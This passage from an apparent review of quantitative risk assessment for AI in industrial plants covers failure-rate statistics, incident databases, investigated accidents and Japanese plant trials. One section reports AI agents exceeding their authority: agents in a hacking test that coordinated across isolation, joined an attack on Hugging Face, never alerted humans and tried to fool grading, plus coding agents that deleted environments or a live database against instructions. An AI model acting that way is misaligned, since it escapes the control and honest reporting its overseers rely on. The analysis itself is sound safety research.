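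An earlier fault tree for the same vessel, which left out the operators, gave 815 in a million. Wen takes the difference as a sign that people compensate for AI failures. That may well be true, but the two calculations don't isolate the effect because they also use different figures for sensor failure. The fault tree uses a 1.25 percent chance that the pressure sensor fails in a year, while the network uses 10.5 to 21.5 percent for sensor failure.

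The word "AI" is also misleading, because Wen applies it to ordinary automatic controls, alarms and trips, most of which learn nothing from data. Their failure rates come from OREDA, a reliability handbook for offshore equipment, and from expert judgement. The figure for model uncertainty, 2.7 to 5.6 percent, is the same as those for network faults, connection faults and insufficient storage, which suggests that it was assumed rather than measured. Wen acknowledges that the study doesn't cover machine-learning controllers, which the industry was still testing, and that its probabilities are suitable only for comparisons. The study therefore provides little evidence about trained models, but it illustrates how unstable these numbers are, since three ways of analysing one simple vessel gave answers that differ by a factor of 8,000.

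### Whether a trained model can have a failure rate

Pumps wear out at random, so an engineer can watch a thousand of them and count the failures, but software doesn't wear out. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), engineers judge safety hardware by its measured random failures, but for software they rely on stricter development methods as the danger increases. On this view, it is a mistake to look up a failure rate for an AI as one would for a pump.

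Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that engineers can divide a power network into generators, breakers and transformers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network this way. Its behaviour may also change with each new release or round of training. They compare assessing its risk to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation", and they propose broad probability bands, each covering a factor of ten or more, instead of precise figures. They are writing about general-purpose AI, though, and a small model that adjusts one valve and never changes after training would be much easier to assess.

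*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point as Leveson, that danger can arise without any component failing. An engineer counting failures would have found none in the model that let silt collect in the cooling jacket.

The argument for assigning failure rates to a model is that its inputs can vary randomly even if the model itself does not. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks. If its sensitivity is 99.9999 percent, it misses one person in a million, but only among the people and environmental conditions that the figure covers. In the resin plant, the model may always respond to the same readings in the same way, but the readings vary with the weather, the ingredients and the state of the probes. An engineer who can describe that variation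 statistically can estimate how often the model will go wrong, though the estimate stops being valid when the company changes its ingredient supplier.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) built reliability models for trained components and linked them to the safety requirements of the whole system. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, some of whom work for Britain's safety regulator, used a model that classifies X-ray images of welds to show how a company might decide whether the risk from a model is as low as reasonably practicable. Weld images are a favourable case because inspectors can check the model's answers against welds of known quality, whereas nobody can test a reactor controller on many real runaway reactions.

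The lower the rate of unsafe commands a company wants to prove, the longer it must test. If a model sends unsafe commands at an average rate of *r* per year, the probability that it sends none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *r*, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so *T* must be at least about 3/*r*. To show that the resin model sends fewer than one unsafe command in ten years, the company needs 30 plant-years without one, which ten similar plants could supply in three years. To show fewer than one in a million years by the same method, it would need 3 million plant-years.

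Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore seem right that testing alone isn't enough where people need very high confidence. They ask for a thorough understanding of how critical components work, and in the 2024 edition of their report they considered near-complete understanding infeasible for machine learning. But if a plant has good separate layers of protection, people don't need very high confidence in its controller. Testing can establish a modest failure rate for the controller, and a trip and a relief valve, which engineers do understand, can provide the remaining protection. The company would have to restart the test count after each update.

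The risk is harder to calculate if an agent can change the plant's settings. If it raises the alarm limit, the operator has less time to respond, and the 0.1 for the operator's response is no longer valid. The agent's behaviour then affects several factors in the multiplication at once, and no amount of data on how often it makes mistakes will correct the result. Koelemij's rule that AI must not touch the protection layers is valuable partly because it allows the risk to be calculated this way.

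### The newest models

Recent quantitative work on AI risk mostly deals with dangers other than industrial disasters. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a formula much like LOPA's. They multiply the frequency of a triggering event by the probability that the whole chain of events follows and by the harm. Where data are missing, experts give a most likely value and a range for each step. A computer then repeats the calculation many times with random values from those ranges, which produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single number. Murray and colleagues have applied the method to cyberattacks that use AI. An engineer could adapt it to a refinery, but would still need someone's estimate of how often the AI goes wrong.

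*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) objects that expert estimates of that kind make risk assessment subjective. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues found that most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". Correcting it is laborious because any two inputs might be related. A model with five inputs has ten pairs to consider, and one with ten inputs has 45, so a more detailed model can easily end up less reliable. They suggest building several different models and checking whether the models agree on which precautions help most. This is close to Bridges and Dowell's advice to trust comparisons more than totals.

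Jackson and colleagues focus on the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it, but the obstacle they consider most basic, a lack of past cases to check predictions against, also applies to plants. Forecasters can compare flood models with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that people want to predict haven't happened, and few people have documented the near misses. Chemical companies also document too few near misses. Bridges and Dowell think staff should report between 20 and 100 for every actual loss, but estimate that they report about two. A company can learn about the first factor in the multiplication each time a trip catches an unsafe command from a trained model, but only if somebody records the event.

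## Recorded incidents and investigated accidents

Public collections of AI failures contain very few industrial cases and no obvious industrial AI disaster. This is only mildly reassuring, because the collections rely mostly on news reports. A company seldom has a reason to tell anyone outside the plant when an automatic shutdown stops a trained model's unsafe command from causing harm, and a reporter who covers an explosion may never learn that a model helped to cause it. Nobody has published how many plants have run such models or for how long.

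### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit group launched in November 2020, accepts reports from the public and draws heavily on journalism. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reported that it held more than 1,200 incidents, including near misses. An entry may describe a single crash, or it may combine many related events because a journalist wrote about them together.

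The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses the same reports, so it isn't independent evidence for what the database contains. A language model sorts the reports by type of risk, cause and severity, and according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it has classified 1,600 incidents.

The OECD's monitor is larger and more automated. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service supplies events that mention AI or related topics, such as self-driving cars. Language models then label each event as an incident (AI led to actual harm), a hazard (it plausibly could have) or neither. The OECD doesn't verify the news reports. Globaia's *Already Happening*, an online catalogue of AI failures, says the monitor has over 14,000 entries.

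The total depends a lot on what one counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines the OECD's data with the AI Incident Database and a third collection. After screening the OECD's reports for actual harm and merging duplicates, it counts 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

Few of the incidents classified by hand come from industry. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, coded more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database by sector. *CSETv1 Charts* shows 82 in information and communication, 28 in transport and storage, and 3 in manufacturing. Under CSET's stricter definition of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour, the chart gives no figure for manufacturing. Energy, water supply and mining don't appear in either set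 of figures. Hoffmann, who works at CSET, notes that her colleagues didn't choose these incidents at random, so the proportions may not hold for the whole database.

An earlier round of coding covered 100 incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, people died in 8 of them, and 17 involved actual or narrowly avoided harm to physical health or safety. Transport was the critical infrastructure sector that AI harmed most often, with 10 incidents. Energy wasn't among the five most affected sectors.

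An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports only one incident that scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. Serious refinery or chemical accidents would often pollute air or water, so this also suggests that industrial accidents are rare in the database.

Most of the recent growth comes from other uses of AI. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The share it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to the failure of an industrial controller, fell between 2021 and 2025. Such failures may still have become more common, because their share would fall if they increased more slowly than deepfakes.

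### How severity is scored

In CSET's earlier coding, severity ranged from "negligible" to "critical". An incident was "severe" if a few people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were, and "critical" if the same was true of many people. A near miss and a fatal accident could therefore get the same score. That makes sense for learning from failures, since whether a fault kills someone often depends on luck, but the number of "severe" incidents can't be read as the number of fatal accidents.

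The MIT tracker scores each incident from 1 to 5 in ten categories, including physical harm, damage to infrastructure and financial loss. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates each harm from that list alone, without the journalists' commentary, which had led to errors in earlier versions. Spot checks suggested that the severity rating might still differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20 percent of incidents.

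A two-point difference can be very large. On the scale MIT FutureTech gave the Delphi experts, which is based partly on Mylius's work, level 2 covers injuries without deaths and level 4 covers mass casualties.

People don't agree very well on severity either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings from several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard, and ten incidents is a very small sample.

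The OECD's monitor uses a language model to rate each event's severity from up to three news articles. This may work for a deepfake scam, where the articles are about the AI. But the first articles after an explosion report the deaths and damage, and rarely explain what the controller did. If they don't mention AI, the monitor's search for AI-related events will probably miss them. The monitor also collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. In 2026, the Chemical Safety Board published its report on the Louisville explosion of November 2024. If the Board had blamed a trained model, the monitor might have recorded the news as a new event more than a year late, or not at all.

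### Why the counts rise

The AI Incident Database had 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), and 1,366 in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The tracker's latest figure is 1,600, a third more than in October 2025. The total can only rise because old incidents stay in the database, but the number of new incidents per year has also risen.

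Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three possible reasons for such a rise. People may use AI more, each use may cause more harm, or somebody may report a larger share of the harm. Roughly,

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share recorded

If AI use doubles and the share of failures that journalists report rises by half, the number of recorded incidents triples even though AI has become no more dangerous.

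The number of entries can also be a poor measure of the harm. As a test case, Mengesha and colleagues looked for entries about conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries summarised reports about large numbers of users.

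Media attention can raise or lower the count of reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, notes that reports increase when the public is more interested in AI, but that individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is by far the larger effect. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes treating the data as epidemiologists would. Its model divides the count by an estimate of how many people or systems were exposed, corrects for reporting delays, and uses Google search trends to adjust for changes in public attention.

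This is a sensible approach, but it needs an estimate of exposure. For industry, that might be the number of reactors with a trained model in closed-loop control and how many years each has run. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That is probably the right response for industrial AI accidents at present.

### Where the near misses go

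CSET's earlier coding listed 15 near misses and 41 cases of actual harm, with the rest unclear. That is about one near miss for every three harmful events, whereas Bridges and Dowell would want at least 20 near misses for each loss at a chemical company. It is much more likely that the database misses nearly all harmless AI mistakes than that most AI mistakes do harm.

In the resin plant, with every protection layer working, the model would send about 100,000 unsafe commands for each explosion. A database of these commands could reveal a dangerous model long before anyone died.

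But a dangerous command that is stopped in time leaves no victim to complain and no fire for journalists to report. The company loses a batch of resin, and the shift log may list a high-temperature trip with no mention of the model. Even when harm occurs, companies rarely disclose it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' mandatory filings to US securities regulators and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

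Plant owners usually have the best data on failures at their plants. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that companies can collect detailed records of failures in their own systems, but that outsiders can't learn from records that stay inside the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near-miss reporting as one of the choices designers of a public reporting system have to make. That choice may be the most important one for industrial AI, since disasters themselves should be too rare to learn from.

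### No disaster so far

No publicly documented event appears to meet all four tests for an industrial AI disaster (an industrial setting, large harm, no intent to cause harm, and a trained model's output as a necessary cause). The absence of a known case doesn't show that such disasters can't happen and gives only an upper limit on how often they do.

If no events have occurred in *n* installation-years, the upper limit of the yearly rate per installation is about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The resin company's testing time came from the same calculation, applied to unsafe commands instead of disasters.

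Suppose plants with AI controllers have run for 10,000 installation-years without a disaster. The true rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000 installation-years, or about one disaster every 3,300 years at each plant. At that rate, 10,000 plants would have an average of three disasters a year.

The true rate may well be much lower. If disasters happened on average once in 100,000 years, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 years would be 90 percent, and if they were impossible it would be 100 percent. The absence of disasters so far is poor evidence of whether the rate is high enough to worry everyone or too low to matter much.

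The limit is weaker if there are few installations. A hundred plants that have each run an AI controller for five years provide 500 installation-years, which is consistent with a rate of up to 6 disasters per 1,000 installation-years. If companies then installed the same controllers in 10,000 plants, the record would not rule out as many as 60 disasters a year. If deployments are as few as Robert M. Lee suggests, the real number of installation-years for high-hazard processes may be nearer to 500 than to 10,000.

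The rule also assumes that people would recognise an AI disaster if one happened. They would notice an explosion, but they might not discover that a model had contributed to it. If investigators identified the model's role in only one of every three such disasters, the limit would rise from 3/*n* to 9/*n*.

Finally, the installations have to fail independently. If they all share one supplier's updates, five clean years count as only five observations, however many plants there are. The rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers, but solving (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, where *p* is the yearly chance of a disastrous update, gives a 95 percent upper limit of 45 percent. Hardly anyone would believe the chance was that high, but they would need evidence other than the clean record to rule it out.

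### Four failures that investigators have explained

Official investigations of other automated systems can at least show how a bad output gets past the barriers meant to stop it. The four cases below are well known, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate. None of them qualifies as an industrial AI disaster, but the reasons differ.

| Case | Industrial setting | Large harm | Unintended | Trained model a necessary cause |
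|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uber test car, 2018 | No | No, one death | Yes | Probably |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | Financial only | Yes | No |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In both the Lion Air crash of October 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, the sensor reading was false and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

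In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee found that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high because somebody had calibrated it wrongly during a repair. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. An alert meant to warn the pilots when the sensors disagreed didn't work on that aircraft. The pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again a few seconds after they let go. They could also have cut the power to the tail motor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would do so quickly, although the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

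This closely resembles the case of the coated probe in the resin reactor. The controller acted on a false measurement exactly as designed, nothing compared that measurement with the second sensor's, and the last barrier was a person with a few seconds to understand an unfamiliar fault.

The same aircraft had a near miss on its previous flight, when the crew had the same problem, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out the strongest warning they had received and the procedure that had saved them. Neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them, and everyone on board the next flight died.

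After that crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The 737 MAX crashes belong in a comparison group for closed-loop control that relies on a single sensor, rather than in a count of AI accidents, because MCAS, the flight-control software involved, followed fixed rules. A trained model in its place could have failed in the same way, and the failure might have been harder to diagnose.

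### Uber's test car

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop or swerve. But it kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings. When the software identified the danger, a rule meant to prevent needless emergency stops delayed braking by a second.

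The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The remaining safeguard was a safety driver, who was looking at her phone. Uber had previously cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

The board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. This shows how an accident involving an AI system can look mainly like human error. The software's output was probably also a necessary cause, though some of the worst faults were in hand-written rules around the part that recognised objects.

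Other drivers have had the same difficulty. Hoffmann cites an investigation of driver-assistance systems by US road safety regulators, which found many cases where the software handed control back less than a second before impact. The regulators use the term "automation complacency" for when people trust a system too much and stop watching it. The one-in-ten failure rate assumed for the resin plant's operator may therefore be too low.

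The Tempe crash is one of the accidents in which AI controlled a dangerous machine. It involved a car rather than an industrial plant, and it killed one person, which is below the scale of disaster discussed here, but few other cases have such a detailed public account of a learned system's mistake.

### Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its trading software sent out millions of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained the failure in a 2013 order.

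Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new code reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so customers' orders activated it on the eighth server. It should have stopped trading once it had filled each order, but Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, and hadn't tested the old function afterwards. The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

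Nobody had checked the technician's work. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. No automatic limit stopped the trading when the firm's positions grew beyond what it could afford. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

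The Knight incident resembles the flawed update script in Gartner's warning, and the staff's attempted repair illustrates Perrow's point about operators who can't tell what is going on. But the software was not trained on data, and the damage was entirely financial. The incident therefore belongs in a comparison group for faulty updates to automated systems, not in an estimate of how often AI causes explosions.

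### The Iberian blackout

Of the four, only the blackout of 28 April 2025 happened in an industrial system. At 12:33 the power grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Tens of millions of people lost power and trains stopped. Operators had restored the transmission network by early the next morning. Press reports linked several deaths to the blackout, including those of a family who had been running a generator indoors.

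The Spanish government's report of June 2025 and a factual report that October from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, both describe an uncontrolled rise in voltage. Power stations can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too few did so effectively that day. The steps operators took to calm unusual oscillations also raised the voltage.

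The automated decisions came from protection equipment at power stations and substations, which disconnected generators to protect them from damage by high voltage. Some of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss raised it further and more generators disconnected. According to the Spanish report, some disconnected before the voltage had reached the limit at which they were allowed to. As generation was lost, other automatic equipment cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand. This is the standard defence against a shortage of generation, but lower demand tends to raise the voltage, and the grid still collapsed.

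Neither official report attributes the blackout to AI. Both explain the collapse without mentioning a trained model, so nothing suggests that a model's output was a necessary cause. A model may well have played some part in that day's planning, since grid operators and solar companies use them to forecast weather and demand.

The case belongs in the base rate of large grid failures that happen without AI. An earlier blackout, in August 2003, came closer to being a software disaster. An alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without anyone noticing, so operators didn't realise they were losing power lines. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. If a trained model had been choosing which alarms to show, and had hidden the important ones, the blackout would probably have passed all four tests.

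The instability in Spain was real, whereas in Gartner's blackout scenario a model wrongly detects it. Even so, Spain's protection equipment made the instability worse. It would be hard for a model to learn the right response to an event like this, because such events almost never happen.

### Agents that broke into other companies' systems

By 2026 there was direct evidence that AI systems had taken harmful actions nobody had authorised, although none of it came from an industrial plant. The best-documented case was the attack on Hugging Face that July by agents whose hacking ability OpenAI had been testing. According to Globaia's summary of an investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

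The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their instructions, and some called it unethical, but this almost never changed what they did. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. A faulty test was part of the cause, because 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to complete as specified, which pushed the agents to look for ways to fool the grading software.

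Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up wrongly.

These cases are good evidence that agents can exceed their authority in pursuit of a goal, and that the safeguards meant to contain them can fail. They also give a reason to doubt that several copies of one model will fail independently. Among the agents already present when the attack on Hugging Face began, the share taking part rose from about a fifth to over 90 percent within hours. The agents were persuading one another, so the same thing could happen in a group of agents that manage a fleet of wind farms together, but not among controllers in separate plants that can't communicate.

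These reports are much weaker evidence about physical damage. The companies were testing hacking ability, with agents that had tools and instructions for it, whereas a small model that adjusts a cooling valve can't plan a break-in. None of the reports describes damage to machinery. An agent that got into a plant's network would also have to defeat any protection that doesn't depend on software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve.

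Coding agents have also caused trouble during ordinary work. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025 after deciding to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon disputed this and blamed an employee whose access permissions were too broad. Both accounts could be right under the definition used here, because the outage may have depended on both the agent's decision and the permissions. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything.

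Replit's customer recovered the data, and Amazon's engineers restored the service. The equivalent in an industrial plant would be an agent that rewrites a controller's settings because that seems the quickest way to finish a task. The owner could restore the old settings just as easily, but this would prevent an accident only if someone noticed the change before the reactor overheated.

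## Plant trials and experiments

Companies in Japan have let trained models run parts of chemical plants and refineries for several years, apparently without a serious accident. These deployments are good evidence that AI can control a process under ordinary conditions. They are much weaker evidence about how it would handle emergencies, because the companies tried hard to prevent them. Researchers have therefore given language models control of simulated plants and caused faults on purpose. Psychologists have also tested how well people notice when automation is wrong.

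### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. At a plant in Yokkaichi, the chemical company JSR used one to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Changes in the weather disturbed the column. Conventional automation couldn't keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

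From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a trained model directly controlled two valves on one column at a chemical plant, without needing an operator's approval. Yokogawa (2022), which makes industrial control systems and supplied the model, announced that AI had autonomously controlled the plant for 35 days. That description overstates how much of the plant the model controlled.

The model learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward. Engineers trained it on a simulator, where mistakes did no damage, then checked its choices against old plant data, including data from when something had gone wrong. Operators then entered its recommendations by hand before the company connected it to the valves. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which automatically block dangerous actions, and had a plan for what to do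 if the AI malfunctioned.

Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* says the project required at least 30 days entirely under AI control. Yokogawa reports that the column ran for 840 hours with essentially no human intervention and that the product met its quality standards.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The operators have since grown comfortable with it, which may make them slower to stop it if it goes wrong.

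The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. By March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) reported almost a year of stable control, using 40 percent less steam than under manual control, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently. According to Yokogawa's announcement, the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown, but according to its later case study, a new, more stable version replaced it in April 2022. Both may be true if the old model still worked and the engineers preferred the new one. In that case, different models controlled the plant during the 35 days and the following year.

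Yokogawa sells this technology, and neither announcement includes the number of alarms or automatic trips. Even if the model made no dangerous mistakes, 35 days is a very short test. By the rule of three, 35 days without such a mistake is consistent with a true rate of up to 31 a year, and a full year without one is consistent with a rate of up to three a year.

The trial also could not test how the model would handle startup, a dangerous part of operating a column, because the column ran for 35 consecutive days without stopping. In 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people.

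### Refineries and a gas plant

Later deployments have given AI more to do. According to ENEOS (2023), the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks have used a different system to run a butadiene unit at the Kawasaki refinery since January 2023. A year later they began using AI to run a crude oil distillation unit as well. ENEOS (2024) says that this unit has 930 sensors to monitor and that the AI adjusts 13 valves at once to control 24 key factors.

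This job is harder than the one in Yokkaichi because there are more valves and the AI has to keep the unit steady while the refinery regularly switches crude oils or changes how much it processes. ENEOS claims that the AI does this more stably and efficiently than people. ENEOS's undated page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as in regular operation. The 2024 announcement gives no record of failures and doesn't explain what limits the AI's commands.

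Aramco uses Yokogawa's algorithm at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several trained controllers work together to remove acid gases from natural gas. (The companies call them "agents", but they aren't language models.) *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that, in early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and operators had to intervene much less often. The evaluation was still going on, and the companies didn't say how long the system had been running.

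Acid gas often contains hydrogen sulphide, which is highly poisonous, so a mistake could matter more at Fadhili than in Yokkaichi. Yokogawa introduced the controllers in three phases and connected them through the plant's normal control system to use its existing safety functions. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a good safety record at Fadhili would partly reflect those functions.

### Cooling buildings and data centres

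The most informative field tests were done on cooling systems, because researchers have published their methods and some of their difficulties. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two three-month tests by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems. One was at a university and the other in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

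The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. This comparison is much fairer than a company's claim to have beaten manual control, especially since engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand.

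Every five minutes, the AI chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. The software could guarantee that the AI respected 59 limits on its own actions. Another 24 limits applied to the resulting conditions, which the AI had to predict. It sometimes broke these 24 limits, at about the same rate as the conventional controller, partly because the team had set some of them too tight.

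The same distinction applies to the resin reactor. An engineer can guarantee that the model never closes the cooling valve beyond a certain point, but can't give the same guarantee that the contents stay below 165 °C, because their temperature also depends on the silt, the ingredients and the weather.

The researchers also found that their model often ignored the effects of its own actions. The old controller had rarely varied some settings, so the model could fit the historical data well without learning what those settings did. The team discovered this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed sensibly. If the resin company trained its model on years of good operation, the model might likewise never learn what happens when the valve is nearly closed. Sometimes the building managers' limits also contradicted one another, which left the AI with no permitted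 action.

Luo and colleagues retrained the model every day on the latest data, which helps it keep up with ageing equipment and drifting sensors. But the retraining makes the safety record harder to interpret, because if each update counts as a new model, no version was tested for more than about a day.

Meta warns in *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) that a model trained directly on live equipment could let it get too hot, and explains that it trained its own model in a simulator instead. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoided this danger by training only on past records. Their model then controlled the fans and water valves of a large commercial data centre in tests totalling 2,000 hours. They report energy savings of 14 to 21 percent in the cooling system,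 with no violation of safety or operating limits.

Zhan and colleagues made overheating expensive for the model during training, but didn't forbid it. For each temperature sensor, they subtracted from the reward

β × ln(1 + e^(T − limit))

where T is the measured temperature and β sets how much overheating matters. Five degrees below the limit, the penalty is almost zero. At the limit it is about 0.7β, and five degrees above it is about 5β. The reward also falls with the cube of fan speed, because fan power does, so slowing a fan by a fifth cuts its power by almost half. If the designers choose too small a β, the model can earn more by letting the room overheat. The clean record suggests that they chose well for this room, though another room might need a different value.

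The researchers ran their riskier tests, which compared their method with others, on a test rig with 22 servers because violations would be unacceptable in a commercial data centre. Evidence from real sites remains limited, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that it has not kept pace with the algorithms.

### Language models in a simulated chemical plant

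In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and then purifies it. The plant has eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms and 11 automatic trips. In 20 scenarios, it has one or more faults, such as a failed pump, a stuck heater, a false pressure reading or a loss of cooling.

A language-model agent does the work of an operator. It takes in the alarms and readings, identifies the probable fault, and proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed. It can't change or override the trips.

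Vyas and Mercangöz wanted to know how best to check these proposals, since an agent can identify a fault correctly and still choose an action that makes it worse. They tried four language models with five arrangements:

- no check, except that the plant could carry out the command
- approval by a second call to the same language model
- a simulation of the next 30 minutes
- fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure
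- the fixed rules plus a simulation

With 20 scenarios, this makes 400 combinations. The main results were as follows.

| Who responded to the faults | Scenarios that ended in a plant stop, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, with checks | 5 to 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no check | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with approval by the same model | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with fixed rules | 7 |

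Asking Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to approve its own proposals didn't help. The rise from 13 stops to 15 may well be chance, but there is good reason to distrust this kind of check, because a model that misdiagnoses a fault when proposing an action may misdiagnose it again when judging the action. Fixed rules don't share the model's errors, which may be why they helped so much.

The best result was probably close to the limit of what an agent could achieve. In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have kept the plant running. A combination of actions might have worked, but some faults leave an operator with nothing useful to do.

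A plant stop usually means that a trip worked, so stops in a quarter or more of the scenarios don't mean that explosions would be that frequent. The count also includes runs in which the simulation's calculations failed. The 18 stops without an agent don't represent normal operation, because nobody responded to the faults in those runs. A competent human operator would presumably start a spare pump when the main one failed. The experiment shows that these agents do better than having no operator, but not whether they do better than human operators.

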